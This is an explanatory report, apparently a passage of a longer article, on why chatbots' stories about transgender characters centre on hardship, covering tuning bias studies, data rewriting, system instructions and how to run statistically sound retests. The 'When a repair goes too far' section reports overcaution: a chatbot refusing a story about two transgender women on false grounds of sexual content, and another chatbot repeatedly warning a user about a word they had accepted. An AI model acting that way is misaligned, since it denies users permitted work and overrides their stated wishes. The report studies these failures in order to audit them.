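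They also looked for the bias in the reward, a measure of how much more probable tuning has made a text:

reward = log [P(text | prompt) in the tuned model ÷ P(text | prompt) in the model it started from]

The test used 15,600 pairs of insulting sentences, one about a transgender or non-binary identity and the other about men or women. An unbiased model would give the higher reward to each group half the time. After both kinds of tuning, Llama 13B gave the higher reward to the sentence about the transgender or non-binary group in 92% of pairs. But the rewards didn't track the texts very well. When fine-tuning preceded DPO in Llama 7B, this percentage fell from 83% to 78%, which would have looked like an improvement to a developer who checked only the rewards, but the gap in the model's texts doubled from 6.8 to 13.6 points.

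Developers could easily have missed the problem. Ovalle and colleagues reviewed the bias tests that the makers of 15 leading models reported, and found that the tests consistently compared men with women but rarely covered anyone else. The obvious remedy is to run the same tests on transgender and non-binary identities after each stage of tuning. The four models in the experiment are small by current standards, and commercial developers also use other tuning methods, so the results may not hold for ChatGPT or Claude.

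Tint (2025), in *Guardrails, not Guidance*, proposes a different way tuning could matter. On this account, training teaches models to respond carefully to openly prejudiced language but does little for subtler cases and may make them worse. Tint gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, pairs of questions that meant the same thing but differed in how far they assumed traditional gender roles. A classifier labelled the emotions in the replies. In six of the seven models, the more traditional wording got slightly more neutral replies, many of them guarded or corrective. In a second experiment, wording closer to queer slang was associated with more negative emotion in all seven models.

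The explanation is reasonable, but Tint inferred it from reading the replies and didn't compare models with and without such training. Some of the examples are also doubtful. GPT-4o sorted the questions and put "Why do people hate Hillary Clinton?" in the traditional group. A guarded reply to that probably has more to do with the word "hate" than with gender roles. The slang experiment used randomly chosen Quora questions, few of which are likely to have contained much queer slang, so it may partly have measured informality. Tint acknowledges that other kinds of slang might have the same effect.

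### What the request implies

The stories may also reflect a reasonable reading of the request, since a user who names an identity may be hinting that it matters. If so, the stories result from a wrong guess about what the user wants, and they may make the chatbot's representation of transgender people seem more distorted than it is.

The tests with paired prompts show that naming the identity changes the story, but they don't establish why. The chatbot may infer that the identity is relevant, but the same result would occur if the word "transgender" simply made gender-related words more probable.

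An auditor could begin by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "His being transgender isn't what the story is about". If hardship then disappears from the output, users can easily fix the problem by adding a similar sentence. But the test wouldn't show why the chatbot focused on hardship, because a chatbot that follows instructions might change its output whatever the cause.

Mentioning the identity without drawing attention to it would be more informative. The request could include a character sheet listing Alex as 34, from Leeds, transgender, allergic to cats and bad at parking. If the chatbot had been treating the identity as a hint about what the story should cover, that hint should now be much weaker, and the story should be as likely to involve cats as gender. If the word "transgender" itself makes the chatbot write about gender, the story will still do so, for example by having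 Alex explain pronouns to the dealer.

The auditor should also ask for stories about a left-handed man, a widowed man and a vegetarian man. If the left-handed man's story centres on the difficulties of being left-handed, the chatbot builds its plots around any trait the user names. The problem would then affect other characters too, although the stories about transgender characters would still be more painful.

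### Telling the causes apart

| Proposed cause | Evidence so far | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Source texts | Inferred from untuned models and from counts for other groups | An untuned model focuses on gender about as often as similar passages in its training text do |
| Filtering | Researchers have tested what filters remove, but not how this changes stories | A model trained on filtered text focuses on hardship more often than one trained on unfiltered text |
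| Tuning | Tested by experiment in four small models | The same opening leads to hardship more often after tuning |
| The request | Researchers have tested the effect of naming the identity, but not the reason for it | Hardship fades when the identity is one detail among many |

The Olmo models are well suited to this because the Allen Institute for AI publishes their training text and versions from different stages of training. An untuned model doesn't reliably follow requests, so the auditor would give every version the opening of a story to continue, such as "Alex, a transgender man, walked into the car dealership." The auditor would then compare the results with continuations of the same opening with "a man" instead of "a transgender man."

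For the counts, the auditor could collect passages that mention transgender people and have readers mark whether gender or hardship is the main topic. The passages should be stories, since a news archive would contain more accounts of discrimination than a collection of fiction. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) drew millions of three-sentence passages from Dolma, an earlier training set for Olmo, to study storytelling. Those passages would be a convenient place to start, although three sentences are sometimes too few to show what a story is about.

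Suppose 30% of the untuned model's stories focused on hardship, compared with 45% after tuning and 12% when the tuned model received the character sheet. The training text would then explain much of the pattern, tuning would have strengthened it, and the wording of the request would largely determine whether users saw it. A developer wouldn't have to choose just one of these causes.

### Changing the data

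If the source texts are the cause, an obvious remedy is to add text by transgender and non-binary people. The people Gaba and colleagues interviewed suggested training data with more real experiences of gender. None of the studies described here measured how such data affects a chatbot's stories. The smaller gap in New York Times articles suggests that the choice of sources can matter, but Dodge and colleagues warn that it would be hard to correct many biases at once this way.

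A collection of community writing might also increase the focus on hardship, because people often write about being transgender when they are coming out, looking for a doctor or having trouble at work. It would be better to include transgender people's writing about other subjects. But much of that writing doesn't mention the writer's gender, so a model couldn't connect it with transgender people unless someone got the writers' permission to label it.

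Changing the wording of existing text is easier, and Bartl and Leavy (2024) measured its effects in *From Showgirls to Performers*. They compiled 692 pairs of gendered words and neutral alternatives, such as "fireman" and "fire fighter", and replaced the gendered words in a small collection of news, web and encyclopedia text. In a second version, they also changed "he" and "she" to "they". They fine-tuned three models on each version, for either one or three passes through the text, producing four tuned copies of each model.

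| Measure | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for stereotypes about men and women (ideal: 50%) | 57% → 54–55% | 56% → 51–52% | 60% → 49–56% |
| Hurtful completions after LGBTQ+ terms (ideal: 0) | 14.6% → 11.2–12.6% | 14.2% → 11.4–15.4% | 5.0% → 3.5–6.6% |
| Bias against queer people in Reddit sentences (negative scores mean bias) | −1.7 → −1.1 to −0.4 | −0.3 → −2.9 to −2.2 | 1.5 → −0.1 to 2.2 |

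Stereotypes about men and women declined in every version, but the other results are mixed. GPT-2 improved on all three measures. Phi-1.5, the newest of the three, became more biased on the Reddit sentences in all four versions. RoBERTa got better or worse depending on the text and the number of passes. Reporting only the best version of each model would make the method look much more reliable than it is.

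There's little reason to expect this training to change stories about transgender people, because replacing words like "fireman" doesn't give a model examples of a transgender man doing something ordinary, such as buying a car, without trouble. Bartl and Leavy didn't test any such stories. Changing every "he" to "they" could also cause harm. One of their examples makes this change for a man who "told newsmen" something. A model that did this too often would misgender transgender men who use "he".

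### Asking users and instructing the chatbot

Participants in the study by Gaba and colleagues also proposed that chatbots ask clarifying questions. A chatbot might ask whether the user wants a story about being transgender or a story whose hero happens to be transgender. This addresses the ambiguity directly, but its effect has not been measured, and a chatbot that asked only when the character was transgender would still be singling out that identity.

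A developer can also change the system instructions, the standing text that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. This takes little work and is easy to reverse. But in research on a related problem, Wang and colleagues told models to be unbiased, and the models usually got worse at recognising relevant differences between groups. A more specific instruction might work better, such as one to treat a character's gender as one fact among others unless the user asks for more. The developer would have to test it on stories, because better answers to general fairness questions wouldn't show that it improves them.

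Instructions are a poor way to get transgender characters to appear at a chosen rate. Jang and colleagues found that a model can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. A developer could instead use an ordinary random number generator to choose some characters' traits, then add those traits to the request. But this would put the word "transgender" in the request, which could bring on the focus on hardship. Developers should therefore address that focus before making transgender characters more common.

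### When a repair goes too far

A remedy can fail by being applied too broadly. Ungless and colleagues describe a chatbot that refused to write a story about two transgender women on the grounds that it wasn't supposed to produce sexually suggestive responses, although the request hadn't mentioned sex. They also found a real conversation in which a user taking oestrogen said they didn't mind a word that is often a slur, but the chatbot kept reminding them that it was derogatory. In both cases, safety measures seem to have been triggered by a word, regardless of the context.

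Attempts to make outputs more diverse sometimes add identities where they don't fit. In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after it had depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where that made no sense.

An auditor can check for such faults with requests that a cruder repair would get wrong:

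| Overcorrection | Request | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Forced cheerfulness | A story in which a transgender man's father misses his wedding and never apologises | The father apologises |
| Erased hardship | A training case about a landlord who evicts a tenant for being transgender | The text gives another reason for the eviction |
| Refusal | A story about two transgender women on a camping trip | The chatbot refuses, but accepts the same request about two women |
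| Identities that don't fit | A summary of a meeting between named people | The summary gives someone a gender identity that the notes don't mention |

The best result depends on the standard the developer chose, but these would be failures under nearly any standard because the chatbot isn't doing what the user asked.

Refusals can also make a remedy look more successful than it is. Suppose 40 of 200 stories focus on hardship before the remedy. Afterwards, the chatbot refuses 60 of the 200 requests, and 28 of the remaining 140 stories focus on hardship. The count has fallen from 40 to 28, but the rate is still 20%. The auditor should publish the number of refusals and calculate the rate from only the stories the chatbot writes.

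### A worked retest

Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's stories about transgender people running errands focus on hardship, and a developer hopes that a new instruction will reduce this to 10%. The usual choices are to accept a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and to want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (this chance is called power). The number of stories needed from each version of the chatbot is approximately:

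n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. For a fall from 20% to 10%, this gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01 = 196. A slightly more exact formula gives 199, so the auditor needs about 200 stories from each of the old and new versions.

| Fall to detect | Stories needed from each version |
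|---|---|
| 20% to 5% | about 75 |
| 20% to 10% | about 200 |
| 20% to 15% | about 900 |
| 20% to 18% | about 6,000 |

These numbers hold only if every story is classified correctly. Suppose a model judge correctly flags 80% of the stories that focus on hardship and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 20% of all stories before the change and 12.5% after it. This apparent fall is smaller than the real one, and detecting it takes about 375 stories from each version.

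A recent medical audit is a good example of how to report the results. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026), Young and Matthews asked 17 models how much pain a patient was in and whether to prescribe opioids. The patients differed in race and sex but not in whether they were transgender. None of the 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

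Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changed its answer to an identical prompt, which they call the noise floor. In their first study, two replies to the same prompt disagreed about a strong opioid between 2% and 18% of the time, depending on the model and how the prompt identified the patient. If a model gives a different answer for a Black patient in 10% of cases, that means little when its answer for the same patient changes just as often.

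The noise floor matters even more for stories, which vary a lot. If each story has a 20% chance of focusing on hardship, two stories from the old version will differ in this respect 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). If the new instruction cuts the rate to 10%, an old story and a new one will differ only 26% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8). A developer therefore can't treat that 26% as the share of stories the instruction changed, because the old version varies more than that by itself. The instruction's effect shows in the direction of the changes, since 18% of pairs lose the focus on hardship and only 8% gain it.

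Young and Matthews also report the smallest difference that each test could have detected:

smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × s ÷ √n

Here n is the number of pairs and s is the standard deviation of the differences within them. For strong opioids in the first study, the smallest detectable difference was between 4 and 14 percentage points. In the story example, s is about 0.5 and n is 200, so it is about 10 points. Publishing that figure lets readers see that the test would probably miss a fall from 20% to 17%.

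Their audit also shows why a retest needs a variety of invented people. One model seemed to rate the pain of nearly every other group slightly higher than that of white men, but most of the difference came from comparisons with a single invented patient, Greg Baker. The difference almost disappeared when the comparison was with another white man, Todd Walsh. A test in which every transgender man is called Alex could have the same problem.

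The number of different requests also matters. With only six medical cases, Young and Matthews could not get a p-value below 2 ÷ 2⁶ ≈ 0.03 from their case-level test, however many times they repeated each case, so they relied mainly on a set of 50 cases. For the chatbot, 200 different errands would therefore be better than ten errands repeated 20 times.

Settings can affect a chatbot's answers more than who the patient is. For the same white male patient, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models and settings. The auditor should therefore run both versions of the chatbot at about the same time, with the same settings, and save every reply. The expense is modest. Young and Matthews paid less than $15 for the replies they analysed from commercial services.

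If the retest finds hardship in 40 of the 200 old stories and 20 of the 200 new ones, the estimated fall is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17. The developer can say that the instruction helped, but not that it halved the problem. If 30 of the new stories contain hardship, the interval runs from a rise of about 2 points to a fall of about 12. Young and Matthews describe a similar result for opioids as no detected difference, "not proof of none", and the developer would have to say the same or collect more stories.
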